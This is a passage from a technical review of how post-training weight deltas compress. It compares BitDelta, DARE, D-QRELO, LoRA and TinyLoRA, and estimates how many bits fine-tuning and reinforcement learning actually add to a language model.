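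This could also explain part of the overlap between runs. Every run from the same base model starts with the same small weights, where changes show most easily. The chance levels above assume that every weight is equally likely to change, so they are probably too low. A fairer comparison would match the weights by size.

One experiment in *The Path Not Taken* rearranged the weights of two layers without changing what the model computes. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that training changed and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. The paper presents this as causal evidence that the structure of the pre-trained weights guides the updates. But rearranging the weights also moves the small ones, so rounding could also explain the result.

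Another experiment is harder to explain by rounding. RL made the slowest progress when it could train only the principal weights, and close to normal progress when it could train only the weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total. Rounding may still have contributed, because the model computes its answers with bf16 weights, and changes to large weights take longer to show up in those weights.

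Even when two runs change the same weights, they don't change them in the same way. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RL models, each pair trained from the same starting model, and found that the updates had a cosine similarity close to zero in nearly every layer. Averaging the weights of two RL models also lowered mathematics performance, whereas averaging those of two SFT models raised it.

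The runs may still have taught the models the same things. In one RL-trained model discussed earlier, the most useful direction held about 4% of the update's squared size. Two updates could share that direction exactly and still have a cosine similarity of only 0.04 if the rest were unrelated.

### How many bits a sparse update takes

A sparse update can still take many bits to describe, because one has to record which weights changed. If a share q of the weights changed, at positions that are independent of each other, this takes an average of

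$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q) \log_2 (1-q)$$

bits per weight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, and by Mukherjee and colleagues' count 14% of them changed. H(0.14) is about 0.58, so the list of positions alone would take 390 billion bits, or 49 GB.

The record also has to include whether each of those weights went up or down. That takes one bit per changed weight and brings the total to 0.72 bits per weight, averaged over all weights, or 61 GB, without the sizes of the changes. Storing a sign for every weight, as BitDelta does, would take 84 GB.

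SFT and RL also differ less in bits than in the number of weights they change. If SFT changes 90% of the weights, recording which ones changed and in which direction takes about 1.37 bits per weight in the model. That is less than twice as many bits as for the RL update, although SFT changes more than six times as many weights.

These figures are upper limits, because the positions aren't independent and anyone with the base model could predict some of them from the sizes of the weights. Shorter descriptions that don't list individual weights may also exist. For a model with 7 billion weights, a record at 0.72 bits per weight would take about 5 billion bits. Storing one direction per matrix takes less than a hundredth as many, and that was enough to keep most of what RL had added in mathematics.

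## Why compression works on small deltas and fails on larger ones

Most of the models that still performed well after compression with BitDelta and DARE had been fine-tuned fairly lightly, so their weights had changed very little. Heavier training produces larger deltas, and the same methods then lose much more of what fine-tuning added. This is probably because the compression error is proportional to the size of the delta, and a network can tolerate only so much error. If so, how well a delta compresses depends mostly on how far training moved the weights, and may be weak evidence of how much the model learned.

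### Larger datasets, larger deltas

*D-QRELO* reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four different-sized sets of mathematics examples, kept the other settings the same, and measured each delta.

| Training examples | Average size of a change | Average singular value | Entropy of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.018 | 8.93 |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.055 | 9.35 |
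| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.097 | 9.62 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.127 | 9.84 |

The average weight change became 4.4 times larger with 140 times as much data. Earlier compression methods, including BitDelta, lost more of the model's performance as the deltas grew.

The rising entropy doesn't show that the larger deltas hold more information, although *D-QRELO* takes it as evidence that they are more "information-rich". Entropy measures how unpredictable the entries are, but it also rises when a delta is merely scaled up. If every entry becomes 4.4 times larger and is still recorded to the same number of decimal places, the entropy rises by log₂ 4.4, or about 2.1 bits, even though the pattern of changes is exactly the same. The reported rise was only 0.9 bits.

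The singular values are better evidence that the pattern changed. If the deltas had only been scaled up, the singular values would have grown by the same factor as the entries, but the singular values grew sevenfold. The larger deltas therefore seem to spread over more directions, which makes them harder to truncate. The whole shift happened within the first 5 million examples.

More data normally also means more training steps, so we can't tell from this experiment whether compression fails because the model has learned more or because its weights have moved further from their starting values.

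### Results on heavily trained models

Researchers first tested these compression methods mostly on models whose weights had changed by less than 0.0008 on average. *D-QRELO* covers eight models that were trained on much larger datasets and whose weights changed by an average of 0.0024.

The paper's method, also called D-QRELO, stores the signs of the delta as BitDelta does, then applies low-rank truncation to the remaining error. At a compression ratio of 1/8, half the storage goes to the signs and half to the truncated error.

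On average across five of the models, BitDelta lost 56% of the gain from fine-tuning, plain truncation lost 36%, Delta-CoMe (the mixed-precision method) lost 14%, and D-QRELO lost 6%.

BitDelta looks worse here than it should because it had only half as much storage as the others. At BitDelta's ratio of 1/16, truncation lost 59%, so the two are about equally good on these models. The BitDelta results also appear to come without scale distillation, because all twelve scores are identical to those the paper lists for the first stage of D-QRELO, which sets each scale to the average change with no training. Distillation might have helped a good deal, as it did for Llama 2-7B Chat, or not at all, as with OpenChat 3.5.

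The averages are also too favourable to every method. They include two image-understanding tests for which the paper gives no base score, and they are reproducible only if those base scores count as zero. Without the two tests, BitDelta lost 65%, truncation 40%, Delta-CoMe 15% and D-QRELO 7%.

Signs and truncation seem to preserve different parts of a delta. Signs alone lost 56% and truncation alone, at the same size, lost 59%, but together they lost only 6%. Reversing the order, so that the signs encode what remains after truncation, raised the loss to 9%. Using the whole bit budget for truncation lost 36%. Even these large deltas are therefore compressible, but they need about two well-used bits per weight, whereas one was often enough for lighter fine-tuning.

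### Which abilities survive

The averages hide large differences between abilities. The table gives the recovered gain for each test that has a base score. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects.

| Fine-tuned model | Test | Base → fine-tuned | BitDelta (1/16) | Truncation (1/8) | Delta-CoMe (1/8) | D-QRELO (1/8) |
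|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | IFEval | 39.37 → 83.18 | 74% | 84% | 98% | 101% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | IFEval | 34.57 → 82.23 | 70% | 86% | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 18.25 → 63.25 | 66% | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on mathematics | GSM8K | 5.45 → 88.93 | 40% | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 58.74 → 74.13 | 37% | 70% | 88% | 111% |
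| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 27.61 → 61.28 | 35% | 59% | 87% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on mathematics | MATH | 2.6 → 61.2 | 32% | 53% | 82% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench | 10.00 → 30.40 | 3% | 30% | 64% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 7.78 → 45.56 | 1% | 36% | 80% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench | 16.79 → 40.46 | −10% | 26% | 67% | 77% |

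BitDelta preserved about 70% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's gain in instruction following but almost none of its gain in programming. Both abilities come from the same delta with the same compression error, so the delta's size can't be the whole explanation. Harder tasks seem to need a more exact copy of the delta. *D-QRELO* found the same trend within the MATH test, where models generally kept less of their performance on harder problems.

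This pattern fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well. A base model that scores 18 on MMLU-Pro may know many of the answers but fail to give them in the right format, and a rough version of the delta could be enough to fix that. But Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse with DARE. Llama 2 chat models lost most of their gain in following instructions, while mathematics models kept their gains, so compression doesn't always preserve format better than reasoning.

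The base model's existing ability also matters. Even D-QRELO kept only 54% of the AIME gain in a DeepSeek-R1 distillation built on Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 2.6 on MATH and zero on AIME before distillation. It kept 92% in the one built on Qwen2.5-14B, which starts at 64 on MATH and 6.67 on AIME.

### Why another study found almost no loss

Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov tested one-bit deltas in December 2025 and found that they hardly lowered scores, even though two of the models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning, were heavily trained. With one scale per matrix, the average over five multiple-choice tests fell from 71.34 to 71.05 for Qwen3-14B and rose from 70.74 to 71.06 for Phi-4-reasoning. With a separate scale for each row or column, the averages were 71.71 for Qwen3-14B and 71.00 for Phi-4-reasoning.

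Base models tend to do well on such tests, so there was probably little gain to lose. A model can keep most of its total score while losing most of its gain from fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, for example, BitDelta lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 74.13 to 64.44, which preserved 87% of the fine-tuned score but only 37% of the gain.

Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov also trained their scales, using a small sample of ordinary web text. They first matched each layer's output on 50 passages, then trained all the scales together on another 150.

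The length of the answer may matter too. Testers usually score this kind of multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities the model gives each listed answer, so the model doesn't write anything. On AIME, the distilled models could write up to 20,000 tokens. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of a compression error that ruined the answer, a one-token answer would almost always be unaffected, but a 10,000-token solution would avoid such an error only 37% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

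### Falling below the base model

After compression with BitDelta, the DeepSeek distillation of Qwen2.5-14B scored 20.95 on MATH, compared with 64.15 for the base model and 92.25 for the full distillation. The 32-billion-weight version scored 22.75, compared with 62.40 for its base model. Compression therefore did more than remove some of what fine-tuning had added, since that alone should never leave a score far below the base model's.

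The compressed delta therefore harmed the model. The compression error may act as noise that disrupts abilities the base model already had, or an imperfect delta may start the model on a long chain of reasoning that it can't finish. These figures also depend on the set-up, since Xiong and colleagues found that BitDelta kept 58% of the same 14-billion-weight model's gain on MATH-500. The two groups probably used BitDelta differently, and distillation of the scales may account for some of the gap.

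### How much error a network can absorb

Keeping only the signs of a Gaussian delta loses about 36% of its squared size, so the error is about 60% (√0.36) as large as the delta. If the delta is 2% of the size of the weights, the error is 1.2%. If the delta is 20%, the error is 12%. The error is the same fraction of the delta in both cases, but the larger delta adds ten times as much noise to the weights.

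*Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) gives a formula for the effect of such errors on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Write $W_l$ for the weights of layer l and $E_l$ for the error in them. For small errors,

$$\text{rise in perplexity} \approx \sum_l a_l \frac{\|E_l\|^2}{\|W_l\|^2}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $a_l$ is a constant that reflects how sensitive the layer is. If the error is always 60% of the delta, a delta 4.4 times as large raises perplexity by about 19 times as much. The growth from 100,000 to 14 million training examples would be enough to turn a negligible loss into a serious one.

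The theorem is about rounding a model's full weights, so applying it to deltas is an extrapolation. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) adds that the theorem holds only approximately, for small errors near a trained optimum, and that it covers errors in the weights, which may differ from errors in a layer's output. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model can solve a problem.

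Layers differ in sensitivity, as the constants $a_l$ suggest. *D-QRELO* compressed a quarter of the layers at a time, and performance usually fell most when the early layers were compressed. The normalisation layers, which keep signals inside the network at a steady scale, hold very few weights, but compressing them reduced performance far more per weight than compressing any other part.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured tolerance directly by adding random Gaussian noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics didn't change at all until the noise had a standard deviation above 0.0015. Programming declined gradually and then collapsed:

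| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programming problems solved | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

A basin is the flat region around a trained model. The basin of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight one, while a model with half a billion weights barely had one. This may partly explain why larger models survive DARE better. Harder tasks had narrower basins, which fits the losses on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

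The flat bottom depends partly on how one measures performance. When Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities the model gave to text instead of counting correct answers, performance declined smoothly. Inside the basin, the noisy model often worded its solutions differently but reached the same result. A benchmark can therefore show no loss even though the model has changed in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

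### Comparing compression errors with the basin

The same paper lists how far fine-tuning moved several models, which allows a rough check. Chen and colleagues take the size of the basin to be about 251, the total length of noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 across about 7 billion weights. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B is a distance of 26 from its base model, and the DeepSeek distillation of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 359 from its base. The table multiplies these distances by the relative errors of sign-only compression (0.60) and of DARE (3 at a drop rate of 90%, about 10 at 99%).

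| | Qwen2.5-7B chat model | DeepSeek distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delta | 26 | 359 |
| Error from keeping only the signs | 16 | 216 |
| Error from DARE, 90% dropped | 78 | 1,077 |
| Error from DARE, 99% dropped | 258 | 3,572 |

For the chat model, the errors from the signs and from DARE at 90% are both far inside the basin, while DARE at 99% reaches the edge. Yu and colleagues saw something close to this in other lightly trained models of this size, which tolerated 90% but not 99%. For the distillation, even the error from the signs comes close to the edge, and the error from DARE at 90% is far outside it. Consistent with this, Xiong and colleagues found that the distillation scored far below its base model on MATH-500 after BitDelta compression.

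The agreement is encouraging, but the check is crude because it assumes that both deltas are Gaussian, that their errors behave like noise spread evenly over the weights, and that models with different training have basins of the same size. Chen and colleagues also conclude that all the ordinary fine-tuning they measured stayed within the basin, though the distillation, at 359, is clearly outside it.

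In the table, deleting the chat model's delta completely moves the weights by only 26, a tenth of the width that random noise can cover with little effect. Yet this turns the assistant back into a base model. Training evidently moved the weights in a direction where a short step changes behaviour a great deal, whereas the same step in nearly any random direction changes very little. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful direction, and even a small step that way destroyed every ability they tested.

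Together these results explain why compressing a small delta works. The compressed delta still points partly in the useful direction, and the error points in directions that barely affect the model's output. As the delta grows, the error eventually becomes large enough to affect the output noticeably.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Tang and colleagues approach the same question through the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. If E is the error that compression adds to the fine-tuned weights, they approximate the change in loss by

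$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=0}^{C-1} \langle \nabla L_c, E \rangle$$

They divide the straight path from the fine-tuned model to the compressed one into C steps. The gradient $\nabla L_c$ gives how fast the loss changes with each weight at step c. The angle brackets mean that each entry of the gradient is multiplied by the matching entry of the error, and the products are added up. Each product is positive if the error in that weight raises the loss and negative if it lowers it.

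For DARE, the terms from deleted and enlarged entries should cancel on average. BitDelta enlarges small changes and shrinks large ones, and there is no particular reason to expect these errors to cancel. For a Llama 3 chat model on school mathematics problems, the sum of these terms was positive under both BitDelta and low-rank truncation, which is consistent with their lower scores.

An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how much the cancellation matters. They divided the weight changes into two groups, multiplied one group by a fixed number and rescaled the other to compensate. When they chose the groups at random, GSM8K scores stayed between 75 and 76. Grouping the changes by sign gave 74 to 76. But when they grouped them by the sign of the change multiplied by its gradient, the score fell to zero or nearly zero at most settings. Even multiplying one of these groups by 0.9 lowered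 the score to 27.

So a model can tolerate very large errors that are unrelated to the gradient, but only very small errors that line up with it. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between random directions and the worst direction.

The account doesn't explain why DARE failed on the model with unusually large changes that Deng and colleagues tested. Its result for DARE is an average change of zero regardless of the delta's size, which implies that DARE should work on any delta.

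The missing piece is that the gradient changes along the path, partly because of the errors themselves. A standard second-order approximation includes this. DARE's errors average zero and have variance $p\Delta_i^2/(1-p)$, so the expected change in loss is

$$E[\Delta L] \approx \frac{p}{2(1-p)} \sum_i h_i \Delta_i^2$$

where $h_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as weight i moves. The errors still cancel to first order, but the squares don't. Doubling the delta quadruples the expected damage, just as in the perplexity formula.

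### Variance is not information

Yao, in *Why Delta Compression Works*, offers an informal explanation from information theory. If the entries of a matrix are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², and one can accept an average squared error of D, the smallest possible number of bits per entry is

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{if } D \le \sigma^2, \qquad R(D) = 0 \quad \text{if } D > \sigma^2$$

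Yao shows that in a small Llama model, the delta has lower variance than the weights, and concludes that this is why the delta compresses better.

The formula explains why compressing the delta takes fewer bits than compressing the whole model. Suppose the network still works with an error of 1.2% of the size of its weights. Storing the full weights that accurately takes at least log₂(1/0.012), or 6.4 bits each. If the delta is 2% of the size of the weights, storing it with the same error takes at least log₂(0.02/0.012), or 0.7 bits per weight. BitDelta uses one bit per weight, which is close to this limit.

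But the whole saving comes from the delta being small. If every entry were ten times larger, the delta would contain the same pattern but need 3.3 more bits per weight for the same accuracy. The calculation doesn't depend on what the model learned from fine-tuning.

The formula also can't account for DARE. For an error as large as DARE's at a drop rate of 90%, it gives zero bits, although DARE often keeps most of the new skill. Squared error weights every direction equally, even though the delta's own direction matters far more than a random one. Yao presents the argument as a rough one about a single layer, and it is useful at that level.

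*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) uses the variance of a layer's delta to measure how much information it holds. Its method, UltraDelta, rounds the entries to four bits and randomly deletes most of them, keeping more in layers with high variance. It reduced the deltas of three Llama 2-7B models to 1/80 of their size and those of three 13B models to 1/133. The compressed models' average scores were slightly higher than those of the original fine-tuned models, at 45.57 against 45.37 for the smaller models and 52.05 against 50.94 for the larger ones.

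These results are impressive, but they come from the lightly trained chat, mathematics and programming models on which DARE already did well. Giving more storage to high-variance layers makes sense because deleting large changes causes large errors, but those layers don't necessarily hold more information. A layer whose changes were random noise could have the highest variance and contain nothing useful.

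### Size or content

An alternative to the usual interpretation of compressibility is that delta compression may succeed because training changed the weights only slightly and the network is robust to small errors in them. Failure would then mean that training changed the weights more, and neither result would be strong evidence of what the changes contain.

A delta that compresses well can still hold a lot of information. The signs in BitDelta's version of Llama 2-7B Chat take up about 6.5 billion bits. A random six-digit number takes about 20 bits, so the signs could in principle record more than 300 million such numbers. No one thinks the chat model learned nearly that much, but the compression result doesn't rule it out.

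One could test the two interpretations by fine-tuning the same base model on made-up facts, such as random six-digit codes for invented people. The base model can't know the codes, so the number a fine-tuned model recalls shows how many bits it has learned. Experimenters would train some models on a thousand codes and others on a hundred thousand, adjusting a penalty or the learning rate so that all the deltas have the same length. They would then compress each delta by the same amount and count the codes each model still recalls. They would also need to repeat the test with the same codes stored in deltas of several lengths.

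If information matters most, recall should fall sharply as the number of codes rises, even with the length of the delta fixed. If length matters most, recall should fall mainly as the deltas get longer. The test wouldn't fully separate the two effects, because adding codes to a delta of fixed length leaves less of that length for each code. Some recall would be lost on either view, so the test would need to measure the relative strength of the two effects.

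Deng and colleagues ran roughly half of this test by penalizing the size of the delta. With the penalty, RoBERTa could lose 99% of its delta with almost no harm, and deleting 99% of BERT's delta lowered its score on the grammar test CoLA only from 59.27 to 57.24. A small Qwen model trained on mathematics also maintained its performance after losing 99% of its delta with the penalty, but did much worse after losing 90% without it.

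This favours the explanation based on size, although these tasks may have needed little from fine-tuning. The data-scale experiment in *D-QRELO* changed the amount of training data, but the delta grew with it. Neither experiment increased how much the model had to store while keeping the length of the delta fixed.

*D-QRELO* also compares truncating a full delta with training a low-rank one from the start. A LoRA adapter of rank 512, trained on the same mathematics data as the fully fine-tuned Llama model, reached 74.37 on GSM8K and 49.8 on MATH, or 83% and 81% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Truncating the full delta to about the same number of parameters kept 77% and 53% of the gain. A better low-rank solution therefore existed, but full fine-tuning was not constrained to find it, and truncation couldn't recover it afterwards. A task may therefore need much less than the delta contains,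 even when the delta resists compression.

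## How few parameters or bits are enough to adapt a model

Compressing a finished delta gives only an upper limit on the information a task needs, because ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to make its changes easy to describe. Researchers can often find a much tighter limit by limiting the change to a small number of trainable parameters before training starts. In one reinforcement learning experiment, 13 parameters were enough for two thirds of a model's improvement in mathematics. Such results are the best evidence so far that some post-training adds very little information, but they cover single tasks, and the same kind of calculation gives far higher limits for a whole assistant.

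### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models while leaving only d numbers free to change. They froze the pre-trained weights θ₀ and wrote the fine-tuned weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

Here z is a list of d numbers and P is a fixed random projection, which spreads each of those numbers over all the weights. Training adjusts only z. A random seed can regenerate P, so anyone with the base model can rebuild the fine-tuned model from just the seed and z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d for which this training reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

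RoBERTa-Large needed 207 parameters on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task with about 3,700 sentence pairs. This is the 200-parameter case mentioned earlier. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with 363,000 question pairs, which is less than four times as many parameters for about a hundred times as much data. At 32 bits each, 207 parameters take up 6,624 bits, or less than a kilobyte.

The 90% threshold is a share of the final score, not of the gain from fine-tuning. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores around 67%. Full fine-tuning brings RoBERTa-Large to about 91%, so the threshold is 82%. A model that reaches it has achieved roughly 60% of the gain over always answering "yes".

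Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks during pre-training. It kept falling as pre-training continued, and it was generally lower for larger models too. The researchers interpret intrinsic dimension as the length of the shortest description of a task for someone who already has the model. The drop during pre-training supports the superficial alignment hypothesis better than compressing a delta does, because the fine-tuning method stayed the same and only the pre-training changed.

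### Low-rank adapters and their limits

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took up this idea and guessed that the change to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". LoRA freezes the matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has rank r:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

α is a fixed scale, and B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. For a matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ parameters. On GPT-3, using rank-4 adapters on two matrices per layer reduced the storage needed for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

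Their tasks, such as summarising conversations, were easy by later standards. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-7B on harder material. Some runs used billions of tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages, and others used a much smaller set of questions and answers. The table gives their best reported scores in per cent, except for ranks 16 and 64, where the scores come from the fourth pass through the data.

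| Training data | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | – | – | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | – | – | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | – | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |

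When trained on billions of tokens, even rank-256 adapters performed well below full fine-tuning. On code, full fine-tuning needed only a fifth of the tokens to do about as well as the best adapter. When trained on questions and answers, the high-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning, and on a general mixture of chat data, even low-rank adapters matched it in conversation.

But a rank-256 adapter is not a small update. For a model of this shape, it has about 640 million parameters, which take about 10 billion bits at 16 bits each. That is more than BitDelta's signs take.

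*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, is partly a reply to these results. The company agrees that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets. On two post-training datasets of more typical size, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but then slowed down, and those with lower rank slowed sooner. Adapters needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did. They did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, than when they covered the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights.

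Some reported differences between methods come from the learning rate. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared LoRA with nine proposed improvements and found that the best results of all of them were within 1–2% of each other once each had a suitable rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning beat LoRA at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. But at the learning rate chosen in advance, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best, compared with 0.2 points for full fine-tuning.

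LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model's weights differently even when their scores match. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) took the singular value decomposition of the weights before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions. Even when it reached the same accuracy, LoRA added large new directions unlike any of the old ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. Shrinking these after training hardly affected performance on the new task but restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so they were a cause of forgetting.

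The size of an adapter that reaches a given score puts an upper bound on how much information the task requires. Full fine-tuning on the same data may have taught the model other things as well, so the adapter can't be treated as a compressed copy of what full fine-tuning did.

### What a parameter can hold

Comparing adapters with datasets requires knowing how many bits a parameter can store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options and so carried 11 bits, which gives each sequence 64 × 11 = 704 unpredictable bits. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 504.

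On a very small model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. These figures were still rising slowly when training ended.

Pre-training didn't help with this kind of memorising. An adapter on a randomly initialised model stored slightly more than one on a pre-trained model, once training could also adjust the overall scale of the output. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the opposite for language tasks, which needed fewer trainable parameters as pre-training went on. Pre-training makes it easier to learn things related to what the model already knows, but not arbitrary new facts. So a task that fits into very few bits was probably close to the model's existing abilities.

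The measurements also help explain the programming results. By Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb, language data contains about one bit per token, so the 73 million tokens of programming questions contain around 73 million bits. A rank-64 adapter has 160 million parameters and can store at least 320 million bits, yet it scored eight points below full fine-tuning. The adapter was probably harder to train, since it seems unlikely that it ran out of capacity.

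*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a more extreme example from reinforcement learning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B scored 79.29% with either a rank-1 or a rank-4 adapter, 73.1% with rank 64 and only 4.7% with rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent anything a rank-1 adapter can, so the failure came from unstable training under settings shared by all ranks. The result comes from a single random seed, but an adapter's failure is still poor evidence that a task needs more information than the adapter can hold.

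### Bits per episode of reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in RL on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. The lab ran these tests on the base model Llama 3.1 8B rather than a Qwen model, because Qwen's pre-training included material that improves mathematics, which would make it harder to tell what RL had added. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning learned in almost the same way, and all the resulting models began to check their work and backtrack. *Tina* describes models with 1.5 billion weights, trained with RL and LoRA, that compete with fully fine-tuned models built on the same base.

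The company had expected this from an argument about information. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example answer tells the model something about what to write. In the usual form of RL, the model writes a whole answer, called an episode, and receives one reward at the end. The update from one episode is

$$G = S \cdot A, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{answer})$$

S is the change that would make the answer more likely, and A, the advantage, is how much better the reward was than average. One can calculate S from the model and its answer without knowing what the trainer rewards. Everything the update reveals about the reward function R must therefore come through A:

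$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left side is the information the update carries about R, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage. If answers are either right or wrong, H(A) is at most one bit. It falls to 0.47 bits when the model is right 90% of the time, and to zero when the model is always wrong and so learns nothing.

The training run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, far more than are needed to store that much information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 5.3 million answers in total. Listing which of its stored weights changed, and in which direction, took 61 GB in the calculation above, about 90,000 times as many bits as the rewards supplied.

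Most of an RL update is therefore a by-product of the answers the model happened to write. Someone with the base model, the prompts, the training code and the random seeds could in principle recreate the whole update from the rewards. The prompts take up space too, so a complete description of the update would be longer than 5.3 million bits, but still tiny compared with 61 GB.

The limit applies to methods that learn only from the final reward. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model could learn much more from each episode if RL also trained it to predict its environment.

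A more serious problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a short recipe can still produce a new ability if running it takes enough computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random weights and learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training program together take very few bits, but no one would say that the ability to play was already in the random weights. Counting reward bits shows that RL receives little information from outside, but it doesn't show that the model could nearly do the task beforehand.

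Tan and colleagues directly compared what supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a common RL method, store in an adapter. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with each method. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as GRPO. They also planted random two-digit secrets in some of the answers in a training set. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret bits and GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

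### Thirteen parameters

A finished adapter with very few parameters avoids the AlphaZero problem, because adding it to the base model takes almost no computation. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters smaller than LoRA allows. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix by

$$\Delta = U \Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

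TinyLoRA takes U, Σ and V from the largest components of the singular value decomposition of the frozen matrix W, usually the top two, so training in effect recombines directions the model already uses heavily. The $P_i$ are small fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the u numbers $v_i$, and many of the model's weight matrices can share them, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

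Training 13 parameters (26 bytes, or 208 bits) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues think this is because in supervised fine-tuning the model has to absorb every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while in RL the reward indicates what matters.

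The 15-point improvement on GSM8K from training 13 parameters looks more dramatic than it is. Elsewhere, the paper cites another group's score of 88.2% for the same model before this training. The gap between that score and the paper's own starting score probably comes from the prompt or how answers were scored. If so, a better prompt might have achieved most of the improvement.

The averages over six mathematics tests are more convincing because the tests include problems on which the untrained models do badly. The table gives the average score after RL, with the recovered gain in brackets.

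| Model | Before RL | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | 100,000 or more | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (29%) | 45.0 (80%) | 46.1 (88%) | 46.9 (93%) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (66%) | 53.2 (87%) | 54.4 (95%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | – | 43.7 (29%) | 52.8 (70%) | 55.0 (80%) | 59.5 |

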